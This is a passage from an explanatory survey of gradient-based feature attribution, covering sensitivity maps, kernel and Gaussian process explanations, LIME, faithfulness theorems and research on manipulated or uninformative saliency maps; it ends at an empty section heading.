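Neuroscientists train classifiers to read mental states from brain scans, and they usually want one map showing where in the brain the classifier finds its information. A linear classifier has one weight for each voxel (a small cube of the scan), and these weights form such a map. A non-linear classifier has no such weights. *Robust Automated Detection of Microstructural White Matter Degeneration in Alzheimer’s Disease* uses a non-linear support vector machine, so it relies on sensitivity analysis instead.

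Averaging the gradients over all scans does not solve it. In the example above, the four gradients average to (0, 0), although the machine needs both features. Kjems and colleagues had avoided this cancellation in 2002 by squaring the derivatives before averaging them. Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2011), in *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps*, applied the idea to kernel machines. The sensitivity of voxel j is

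sⱼ = average of (∂ log p(t | x)/∂xⱼ)²,

where t is the class of scan x. With f in place of log p, both features in the example score 1.

The choice of function affects which scans dominate the map. In the earlier logistic example, squaring the gradient of the probability would weight the case at (1, 1) about 870 times as heavily as the case at (3, 1), so the map would describe almost only the borderline cases. With log p, each scan has a weight of p(1 − p), and the ratio is only 30 to 1.

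Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2010), in an earlier conference poster with the same title, simulated images in which two regions had the same sign in one brain state and opposite signs in the other, so neither region was informative alone. A support vector machine with a non-linear kernel classified 90% of the images correctly, while a linear one did no better than guessing.

They also compared three classifiers on scans of eight people tapping the fingers of their left or right hand:

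| Classifier | Accuracy | Reproducibility of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 99.1% | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression with a kernel | 98.9% | 0.89 |
| Relevance vector machine | 98.0% | 0.44 |

Reproducibility is the correlation between maps from classifiers trained on different people. The relevance vector machine kept only three training scans on average, while the support vector machine kept 64 of 80. The gradient is a sum over the kept scans, so the relevance vector machine's map probably depended heavily on which scans it kept, though this was not apparent from its accuracy.

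Squaring removes the sign, so a sensitivity map cannot show whether more activity in a region favours a class or counts against it. Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues (2012), in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, tried to recover the sign. Six people saw a flickering checkerboard on the left half of a screen, on the right half, on both or on neither. The classifier had to separate "left or right" from "both or neither", a task with the same structure as the two-feature example. Squared maps for each class had a reproducibility of 0.76 to 0.78, but signed averages had a reproducibility of only 0.36.

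They then grouped scans that were similar in both content and gradients, and averaged the signed gradients within each group. Reproducibility rose to between 0.53 and 0.61. The groups also matched the hidden conditions almost perfectly. In one group, "right" scans had an average weight of 0.99 and "left" scans 0.004. Averaging by group is a useful compromise between one map for the whole classifier and one for every scan, although the experiment made the groups unusually easy to find.

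According to Rasmussen and colleagues, Golland and colleagues had proposed a similar method before Baehrens and colleagues, in 2005. It explained support vector machines, a type of kernel machine, case by case, and was meant for studying differences in anatomical shape.

### Kernels that learn from their own gradients

Recent kernel machines use squared gradients during training as well as for explanation. The average gradient outer product is a matrix whose entry for each pair of features is the average product of the derivatives of f with respect to those features. Its diagonal contains the average squared derivatives, so it is a sensitivity map of f. For the function 2a − b, the diagonal entries are 4 and 1, and the off-diagonal entries are both −2. The leading eigenvector points along (2, −1), the direction in which the function changes fastest.

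According to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that this matrix is closely related to the weights a neural network learns. They used it to give kernel machines a comparable ability to learn which features matter. Their recursive feature machine fits a kernel machine, computes the matrix, stretches the inputs along the directions with large gradients, and repeats, usually for at most ten rounds.

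*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) combines this procedure with a tree. It repeatedly splits the data in half along the leading eigenvector, then trains a separate kernel machine on each final group. Among 32 methods, xRFM had the lowest error on a benchmark of 100 regression data sets and ranked third on 200 classification data sets.

The splits also make the explanation more local. In a synthetic example, the output depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. A single recursive feature machine identifies all seven features as relevant. xRFM first splits on x₀ and then finds the right three features on each side. But each group's matrix is still an average over as many as 60,000 cases, so explaining one prediction requires the gradient at that case.

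### Gaussian processes and uncertain explanations

The functions in a Gaussian process's distribution have different slopes, so the gradient that serves as the explanation has a distribution too. The difference quotient (F(x + h) − F(x))/h is normal because it combines two jointly normal values, and its limit as h shrinks to zero is also normal if the kernel is smooth enough. As Seitz explains, if a Gaussian process has mean m and covariance k, its partial derivative with respect to xⱼ is another Gaussian process, with mean ∂m/∂xⱼ and covariance ∂²k/∂xⱼ∂x′ⱼ.

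Suppose a Gaussian process has the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) and a prior mean of zero, and two exact measurements give F(0) = 0 and F(0.5) = 0.4. The prediction at x = 0 then has no uncertainty, but the slope there, which serves as the explanation, is very uncertain, with a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.68.

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, prove that integrated gradients of a Gaussian process also follow a Gaussian process. They motivate this with a linear model whose weights are uncertain. In that model, the attribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline, so its standard deviation is the standard deviation of wᵢ multiplied by |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

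Error bars on the attributions can reveal when the data don't determine how to divide credit between features, which a single number per feature would hide. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, so the data determine only that their weights add up to 1. If the weights have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, the prediction at (1, 1) is exactly 1, but with baseline (0, 0), each feature has an attribution of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71.

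The uncertainty in a feature's attribution is zero when the feature equals its baseline value and generally grows with the distance from it. This zero follows from the definition, so it doesn't show that the feature is unimportant. Butler and colleagues also used 30 measurements to model how long breast cancer patients stay free of disease, with the average patient as the baseline. A few features received most of the attribution, and larger attributions had larger error bars.

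Seitz approximated the integral with a sum because he expected an exact solution to be "tedious at best and impossible at worst". Butler and colleagues later found a closed-form solution for the radial basis function kernel, including a version with a separate length scale for each feature. The formula needs only one evaluation, whereas the sum needs more points for cases farther from the baseline.

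The error bars are only as reliable as the model's estimate of its uncertainty. Seitz predicted Boston house prices using a sparse approximation, which summarises the training data by a small set of points. The number of rooms had the largest positive attribution on average, and the variances were low. He warns that sparse models tend to underestimate uncertainty, so the variances are better for comparing features than for judging one alone. For classifiers, his method approximates only the mean of the explanation, so it gives no error bars for the task to which Baehrens and colleagues first applied Gaussian processes.

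Two papers from 2025 extend this work. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* computes exact Shapley values, with their uncertainty, for Gaussian processes that are sums of separate effects and interactions. Because of this structure, it doesn't need to go through every subset of features. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* applies integrated gradients twice to find interactions between pairs of features. For x₅ + x₅x₆ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the ordinary attributions are 1.5 for x₅ and 0.5 for x₆. Applying the method again splits the 1.5 into 1.25 for x₅ alone and 0.25 for the pair. Half of the interaction is still attributed to single features, so the pair's attribution reveals the interaction but understates its size.

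### Decision trees and forests

A tree with a single split might give a loan applicant an approval probability of 0.2 if their income is at most $40,000 and 0.8 if it is higher. The derivative of this probability with respect to income is zero at every income except $40,000, where the probability jumps and the derivative does not exist. A zero derivative correctly shows that a very small rise in income would not change the probability, but an applicant who is $2,000 short of the threshold gets the same explanation as one who is $30,000 short.

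The zero derivative hardly matters for a single tree, because the path through the tree already explains the decision. But most applications combine hundreds of trees, which gives too many paths to read. Suppose 100 such trees have thresholds spaced $200 apart between $30,000 and $50,000. Their average output rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in 100 small steps. On a graph it looks like a line that rises by 0.03 per $1,000, but its derivative is still zero almost everywhere.

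Finite differences recover the forest's overall slope if the step is long enough. A rise of $5,000 crosses 25 thresholds and adds 0.15 to the output, so the estimated slope is 0.03 per $1,000. A rise of $100 crosses one threshold or none, so the estimate is either 0.06 or 0 per $1,000. Shortening the step improves the estimate of a smooth function's derivative, but eventually worsens the estimate of a forest's trend.

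Scholbeck and colleagues propose the forward marginal effect, which is the change in the prediction, f(x + h) − f(x), without dividing by the step h. The step is chosen to be meaningful to the user. For the applicant with $38,000 and the single split, a raise of $5,000 has an effect of +0.6. The step can cover several features at once, and a separate measure of non-linearity indicates how far the prediction departs from a straight line along the step. Scholbeck and colleagues also average the effects within groups of cases that respond similarly, much as Rasmussen and colleagues did with brain scans. However, every explanation depends on the chosen step, and a long step may lead to a combination of feature values that never occurs.

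Integrated gradients fail on trees for the same reason as plain gradients. Between a baseline of $20,000 and an income of $60,000, the single split raises the output by 0.6, but the gradient is zero everywhere on the path except at one point, so the attribution is zero and completeness fails. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill et al., 2019) extends the method to functions with jumps, including lending models that combine trees with neural networks.

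The basic remedy is to credit each jump to the feature that crosses its threshold, which restores completeness, but the result can be fragile. Suppose a tree outputs 0.8 if income exceeds $40,000 and savings exceed $10,000, and 0.2 otherwise. The baseline is an income of $20,000 with no savings, and the applicant has an income of $60,000 and savings of $40,000. On the straight line between them, savings cross their threshold a quarter of the way along and income crosses halfway, so income gets the full 0.6. If the applicant had only $12,000 in savings, savings would cross last and get the full 0.6. Shapley values with the same baseline give each feature 0.3 in both cases.

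### LIME and its relation to the gradient

Another option is to fit a simple model near the case and explain that. Baehrens and colleagues did this with their Parzen window imitation, which works for trees because it needs only labels. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It has five steps:

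1. Describe the case by components that can be present or absent, such as the words of an email or patches of an image.
2. Create many variants of the case by removing components at random.
3. Run the model on each variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with few features to the outputs by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the explanation.

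For continuous features, random noise can replace removal, and the coefficients are then slopes. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) summarises two results on how these slopes relate to the gradient. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that if the model is linear, LIME's expected coefficients are proportional to the partial derivatives, although the expected error of the fitted model does not shrink to zero. Agarwal and colleagues showed that some natural versions of LIME have the same expected scores as a smoothed gradient.

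The second result is easy to see when the variants have equal weight and are made by adding independent normal noise to each feature. The least-squares slope for a feature is then the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. If the function is smooth, this ratio equals the average gradient over the variants, which SmoothGrad computes. In the logistic example at (3, 1), with noise of standard deviation 1, both methods therefore give (0.059, −0.029) in expectation. Weights that follow a Gaussian function of distance have the same effect as narrower noise.

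The two methods part ways on a tree. SmoothGrad averages gradients that are all zero, while LIME compares outputs and so detects the jump. For the single split and the applicant with $38,000, the alternatives to the gradient give:

| Step or noise width | Change in output after the step | Change per $1,000 | Expected LIME slope per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |
| $5,000 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.044 |
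| $20,000 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.012 |

A tree has no single local slope, so no row is correct. The LIME slope is less abrupt than a finite difference because some variants cross the threshold even when the noise is narrow, but its size depends mostly on the width. An explanation without the width is therefore incomplete.

Potyka and colleagues regard LIME as a natural way to extend gradient scores to models that lack derivatives or have features that change only in steps. They see little reason to prefer LIME for smooth models with continuous features. The gradient of such a model is exact and quick to compute, whereas LIME needs many runs of the model and its scores vary with the random sample.

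### Clusters and anomalies as neural networks

Some models, such as clustering methods and one-class models, have no class probability to differentiate. A clustering method groups cases without labels, and a one-class model learns what normal cases look like and flags the rest. Kauffmann and colleagues, including Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, rewrite such models as neural networks with the same outputs and then apply layer-wise relevance propagation.

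The k-means method assigns each case to the cluster with the nearest centre. The evidence for cluster c over a rival k is the difference in squared distance, ‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖². The squares of x cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. One layer of a network can compute this sum for every rival, and a second layer takes the smallest. With centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the evidence for the first cluster is 16 − 8x₁. At (1, 3) it is 8, and the second feature gets no relevance because both centres have the same value for it. A one-class model with a radial basis function kernel becomes a layer that computes distances, followed by a layer that takes a smooth minimum.

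Without retraining, the network reproduces the original decisions exactly, unlike LIME's linear model. However, relevance propagation depends on a network's structure, so the explanation depends on how the analyst writes the clustering as layers.

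## Is the gradient the most faithful score a feature can have?

Two attribution methods can give the same feature scores that differ greatly in size, or even in sign, for the same prediction. One way to choose between them is by faithfulness, which is how well an explanation agrees with what the model does. Potyka and colleagues use proofs and an experiment to argue that the gradient is the most faithful choice for differentiable classifiers with continuous features. They call the 2010 method gradient-scoring.

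Researchers often measure faithfulness by how accurately a surrogate predicts the model's output near the case. Potyka and colleagues object that this can make a biased model look fair. Their example is a credit model that gives a low score to everyone from one ethnic group. If most people in the group have low incomes, a surrogate that uses only income may predict the model's outputs well. They therefore define faithfulness by what happens when a feature changes.

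### The right sign

A score is locally qualitatively faithful if its sign gives the direction of the feature's effect within some range around the case. If the score is positive, raising the feature within that range must increase the probability and lowering it must decrease the probability. A negative score requires the reverse. The score is globally faithful if this holds over the feature's whole range.

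For some classifiers, no score can be globally faithful. Potyka and colleagues use the example of logistic(x²), which could detect anomalies because it gives a high probability to values far from zero in either direction. As x rises from −0.5 to 0, the probability falls from 0.56 to 0.5, then climbs to 0.73 as x reaches 1. A positive score at −0.5 would therefore have the wrong sign for the move to 0, and a negative score would have the wrong sign for the move to 1. The derivative at −0.5 is −0.25, and its sign is right for any rise of less than 1. At −0.05, the derivative's sign is right only for rises of less than 0.1.

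At x = 0 the derivative is zero, although any change in x increases the probability. Under a stricter version of the definition, which Potyka and colleagues call strong faithfulness, a score of zero must mean that the feature has no effect nearby. No score can be strongly faithful at x = 0.

They prove that the gradient is locally qualitatively faithful for every differentiable classifier. The derivative is the limit of the ratio of the change in output to the change in the feature, so if the derivative is positive, the ratio is also positive for all small enough changes. For a monotonic classifier, in which increasing a given feature always moves the probability in the same direction, the gradient is also globally faithful.

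They also prove that no locally faithful score can have the opposite sign to the gradient, and conclude that all such scores are "qualitatively equivalent" to it. That conclusion is too strong, because the basic definition puts no condition on a score of zero, so a method that gave every feature a zero would count as faithful.

### The right size

For quantitative faithfulness, the scores s must also predict how much the probability C changes when the features change by h:

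C(x + h) = C(x) + s·h + e(h).

Here e(h) is the error of the prediction. Because C is continuous, e(h) approaches zero as h does, whatever the scores are. Potyka and colleagues therefore require e(h) to shrink faster than ‖h‖, the size of the change, so that e(h)/‖h‖ also approaches zero.

Only the gradient g meets this condition. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that g and some other scores s both meet it, and change only feature i, by an amount h.
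2. Both must account for the same change in output, so h·gᵢ + e_g = h·sᵢ + e_s.
3. Rearranging gives gᵢ − sᵢ = (e_s − e_g)/h.
4. The right side approaches zero as h shrinks. The left side does not depend on h, so it must be zero, and the two scores are equal.

That the gradient itself meets the condition needs no proof, since the condition is the textbook definition of a gradient. The theorem is correct, but its force depends on whether very small changes are the ones that matter. In the logistic example, p = logistic(2a − b), the gradient for a at (1, 1) is 0.393. The table compares it with a score of 0.22, which is close to the actual effect of raising a by 1:

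| Rise in a | Actual rise in p | Error of the gradient | Error of the score 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2215 | 0.172 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1 | 0.0375 | 0.0019 | 0.0155 |
| 0.01 | 0.0039 | 0.00002 | 0.0017 |

Between the last two rows, the gradient's error falls by a factor of 100 and the other score's error by a factor of only 9. For a rise of 1, however, the other score's error is less than a hundredth of the gradient's.

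Potyka and colleagues add that the gradient's error becomes negligible next to that of any other set of scores. This is true only for changes where the two sets give different predictions. For example, the scores (0.393, 0) are exactly as accurate as the gradient (0.393, −0.197) when only *a* changes.

### The experiment

Potyka and colleagues then compared the gradient with three other methods on data about 1,372 banknotes, 768 women tested for diabetes and 569 breast tumours. The other methods were LIME; SHAP, which estimates Shapley values; and SILO, which fits a linear model to similar training cases that it selects with a random forest.

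The first classifier was a logistic regression, whose weights show the true direction and order of the features' effects. For each test case, they computed the rank correlation between the weights and a method's scores, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. The second was a neural network with five hidden layers of eight units. It has no such weights, so they compared the other methods with the gradient instead. The average correlations were:

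| Classifier | Data | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Logistic regression | Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Logistic regression | Breast tumours | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |
| Neural network | Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.256 |
| Neural network | Banknotes | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.640 | 0.260 |
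| Neural network | Breast tumours | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.293 | 0.297 |

The network results show which methods resemble the gradient but, as Potyka and colleagues acknowledge, not which method is best. The gradient was also much faster to compute. For the network, it took at most 0.32 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 10 to 33 for LIME and 178 to 3,168 for SHAP.

### Why the test favours the gradient

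The gradient of a logistic regression is its weights multiplied by p(1 − p), so the gradient's correlation of 1.000 was guaranteed for any data. The low figures for SHAP are also largely predictable. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that for a linear function of independent features, a feature's Shapley value depends only on how far the feature lies from its average. The value is the weight times that distance. This formula is exact for the log-odds of a logistic regression and approximate for its probability.

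Suppose a classifier's log-odds are 2a − b and both features average 2. The Shapley values are (2, −1) at (3, 3), in the same order as the weights, and (−2, 1) at (1, 1), in the opposite order. Their correlation with the weights averages zero, although every Shapley value is correct. In the diabetes data, body mass index had the second-largest weight, but its SHAP score for the first woman in the test set was −0.006. A body mass index slightly below average would explain that score. Potyka and colleagues instead interpret such scores as a sign that SHAP doesn't capture the classifier's true behaviour.

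A test based on the other question reverses the ranking. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) also explained logistic regressions, but took each feature's weight times its value as the truth. They standardized numerical features to an average of zero, so for these features the truth was the Shapley value of the log-odds. They also ranked scores by absolute size. SHAP outscored LIME on the same three data sets, by 0.856 to 0.775 for diabetes, 0.898 to 0.810 for banknotes and 0.833 to 0.811 for breast tumours.

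The question being asked only partly explains SHAP's poor result. Over all 20 data sets that Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues used, SHAP averaged 0.396, below LIME's 0.497. Part of the gap may come from estimating Shapley values by sampling, and part may come from yes-or-no features. When such a feature is absent, its weight times its value is zero, but its Shapley value usually isn't. Scaling the features differently raised SHAP's average to 0.618 and lowered LIME's to 0.315, with little effect on the classifiers' accuracy.

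*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) explains why such tests disagree. It shows that eight methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and LIME, fit a linear model to the classifier around the case. The methods differ in which changes to the input they consider and how they measure the fit. When the classifier is itself linear, methods that add a little noise to the features recover the weights, while methods that blank out features or scale them towards zero recover each weight times its feature's value. LIME can belong to either group, depending on how it creates its variants of the input.

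Han and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict life expectancy, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If a ranking is good, these changes should barely affect the prediction. When they set the features to zero, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. For continuous features they still recommend methods that recover the weights, which agrees with Potyka and colleagues. But they also prove that no explanation is accurate for every range of changes unless the model is as simple as the explanation.

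### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger argument for the gradient. It concerns attributions that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone who sees only the attribution can tell how changing a feature affects the output near the case being explained. They apply this question to two tasks. In recourse, an applicant wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better result. In the search for spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the output depends on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

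Each task is a choice between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". A rule for choosing is judged by its probability of being right when the first is true plus its probability of being right when the second is true. For a coin toss, this sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The main theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a sum above 1 for all models. It applies when the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the first condition.

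The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. For these, completeness and linearity require the feature's attribution to equal the model's output at the case minus its average output over the baseline. One can therefore give the model any behaviour near the case, then adjust its output farther away to give the attribution any chosen value.

Suppose the baseline is x = 0 and the case is x = 2. One model outputs x/2. Another outputs x up to x = 1.5, and then its output falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the case, so x has an attribution of 1 in both. But raising x from 2 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's, and no rule that uses only the attribution can distinguish the two models.

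The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. It is 0.5 for the first model and −1 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient can always distinguish a feature that affects the output from one that hardly does, whereas complete and linear attributions still can't guarantee doing better than guessing. This result supports Potyka and colleagues, but again only for small changes.

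These are worst-case results, and a user who knows that the model is nearly linear can do better. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that any attribution that is complete, linear and zero for unused features equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If similar models also receive similar attributions, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. The remainder can still be large for a strongly curved model, as it is for integrated gradients at the saturated case (3, 1) in the logistic example.

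Bilodeau and colleagues also look at average performance. They take models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and calculate how often a complete attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the derivative. If n is 2 and the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the derivative is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. Someone who ignored the attribution and always guessed that the model's output is falling at x = 1 would be wrong only slightly more often, 31% of the time.

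Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular data sets and three image collections, and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on almost every task. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but were also close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so the gradient stayed accurate over a wider range. For the image networks, a change of 10% was apparently too large for the gradient to stay accurate.

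Their alternative is to run the model on changed inputs. They show that if a feature's effect reaches at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, and the output can't change faster than L per unit, then n random trials detect the effect with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials have a 92% chance of detecting it. Checking ten features jointly with a detection probability above 90% takes about 20,000 trials.

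### Faithful to which changes?

A gradient may hold over only a tiny range. Subtracting 0.0001 · sin(10,000(a − 1)) from p in the logistic example changes no output by more than 0.0001, but it lowers the gradient for a at (1, 1) from 0.393 to −0.607. The new gradient meets both definitions of local faithfulness, yet its sign is wrong for every rise in a of more than about 0.0002. Potyka and colleagues would accept this gradient because they hold that an explanation should be stable only where the model is, but it would give the wrong advice to an applicant deciding whether to raise a.

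*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that such ripples, however small, can make the gradients of a nearly linear function uninformative about its outputs for other inputs. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even for sums of one-feature trees, where each Shapley value is the feature's own contribution minus its average. Explaining any finite number of further cases doesn't help. The paper recommends supplying extra information with the explanation, such as a limit on how fast the gradient can change, but accepts that explanations without such guarantees can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

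*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of input changes within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. The paper concludes that gradients fail this test because they measure sensitivity to smaller changes than people want to make. A gradient would meet the first condition if the stated changes were small enough.

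*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that criteria can conflict even when the changes are fixed. Two common criteria are sufficiency, meaning that the selected features alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness, meaning that removing them destroys it. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has both a job and a high income, or both savings and a guarantor, and an applicant has all four. The explanation "job and income" is sufficient but not comprehensive, because without them the applicant would still be approved for having savings and a guarantor. "Job and savings" is comprehensive but not sufficient, because removing them breaks both routes to approval, but together they don't complete either one.

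Faithfulness to one model also involves a trade-off when several models fit the data equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked in Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order). If two features are almost copies of each other, one accurate model may rely on the first and another on the second. A faithful ranking must then change from one model to the other, unless it leaves the two features tied.

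## When do gradient explanations mislead?

Even a correctly computed gradient can mislead a reader about the classifier. For example, two photographs that look identical to a person and get the same label from a network can have very different saliency maps.

### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, wrote a program that searches for small changes to an image that alter its saliency map but not its label. They gave it 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly, and let it change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The program takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that makes the map differ most from the original. It then picks the image whose map changed most among those that kept their label. One version moves the saliency into a chosen region. For a picture of a trailer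 truck, it moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck.

Plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were all vulnerable to attack, though integrated gradients were the hardest to attack. Random noise also changed the explanations. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This is worrying for ordinary users because photographs can be noisy even without an attacker.

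Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. Their program adjusts the altered image x′ to minimize

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where x is the original image, h gives the map, t is the target map and g gives the network's outputs. The number γ sets how strongly the program tries to keep the outputs constant. In one example, a photograph of a dog gets the saliency map of a cat. In another, the map spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

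Dombrowski and colleagues altered 100 images for each of six methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The alterations never changed an image's predicted class, and they typically changed the outputs by only about 0.001.

### Curvature and smoothing

Gradient explanations can differ sharply between nearly identical inputs, even when the output is the same. For example, a network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 0.99), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1), the output is still 1 but the gradient is (0, 1), so the explanation now assigns all the influence to x₂ instead of x₁.

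Points with the same output form a curve, or a surface if there are more than two features, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. For max(x₁, x₂) = 1, the curve has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), so the gradient turns by 90 degrees there. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for smooth networks, the gradient's direction changes between two points on such a surface by at most the greatest curvature times the distance along the surface. Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends, and a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r. Two similar images can therefore have very different maps if the surface bends sharply between them or the path along it is long.

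Having many features makes the problem worse, as Ghorbani and colleagues show for an output that depends on a single weighted sum of the features. If each feature can change by ε, the sum can change by ε times the total of the absolute weights. For n equal weights whose squares add up to 1, that is ε√n. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 features and a 224 by 224 one has 150,528, so the same change per feature can move the sum seven times as far in the larger image. This fits their finding that the maps of small images were harder to alter.

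In this simple model, however, every entry of the gradient scales by the same factor, so the map keeps its pattern. The pattern can change only if the network has several units whose slopes change separately. In such networks, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the input direction that most changes the map is often roughly perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction, so an attacker can alter the map without changing the label.

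The defence that Dombrowski and colleagues propose is to round off the corners. When computing the explanation, they replace each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βu)), which looks like a ReLU for large β and bends more gently for small β. Their limit on how much the map can change is proportional to β. For max(x₁, x₂), the replacement gives these gradients:

| Function used | At (1, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1) | At (2, 0) |
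|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | (1.000, 0.000) |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | (1.000, 0.000) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | (0.881, 0.119) |

With β = 1, the two neighbouring points have almost the same explanation. But at (2, 0), x₂ gets a score of 0.119 even though a small change in x₂ has no effect on the real output.

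In the experiments, values of β around 1 worked well, and lowering β restored the original map of a manipulated image. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a network with a single unit, softplus gives exactly the average that SmoothGrad approximates when its noise follows a certain bell-shaped distribution. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but with much less success.

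Ghorbani and colleagues point out that these attacks do not show that the gradient is wrong. It correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that sensitivity changes quickly between them. Potyka and colleagues, who want explanations to be stable only where the model is, add that researchers observed the instability mainly with discrete data, such as words and whole-number pixel values, where the output itself can jump. That argument does not cover the images of Dombrowski and colleagues, for which the network's output hardly changed.

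The first reply is correct, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know about more than one point. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. The doctor would want the same answer for two scans that differ only by noise, and a smoothed gradient is more likely to give it.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Some maps have the opposite fault and stay the same when they should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes two tests for this. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down until no trained weights remain. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of those labels, so it can only guess on new images. A map that looks the same for the properly trained network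 and the randomized one can't explain what the first has learned.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the outline of the image remains | Signs change, but the outline of the image remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays the same | Map still marks most of the digit as positive |

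Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass. Guided backpropagation fails, and so does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies its map by Grad-CAM's.

The mixed result for gradient times input comes from the multiplication. Black pixels always get zero attribution, so the shape of a white digit on black remains visible even if the gradient is random. The signs of the attributions depend on the network, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the maps still looked alike.

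The design of image networks also produces outlines in gradient maps. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3×3 filter that moves over the image and feeds a ReLU at each position. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area they are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. The pattern changes at an edge, so edges stand out in the map even if the filter is random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. A map that traces a bird can therefore look convincing without being evidence that the network recognised the bird.

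### Objections to the randomization test

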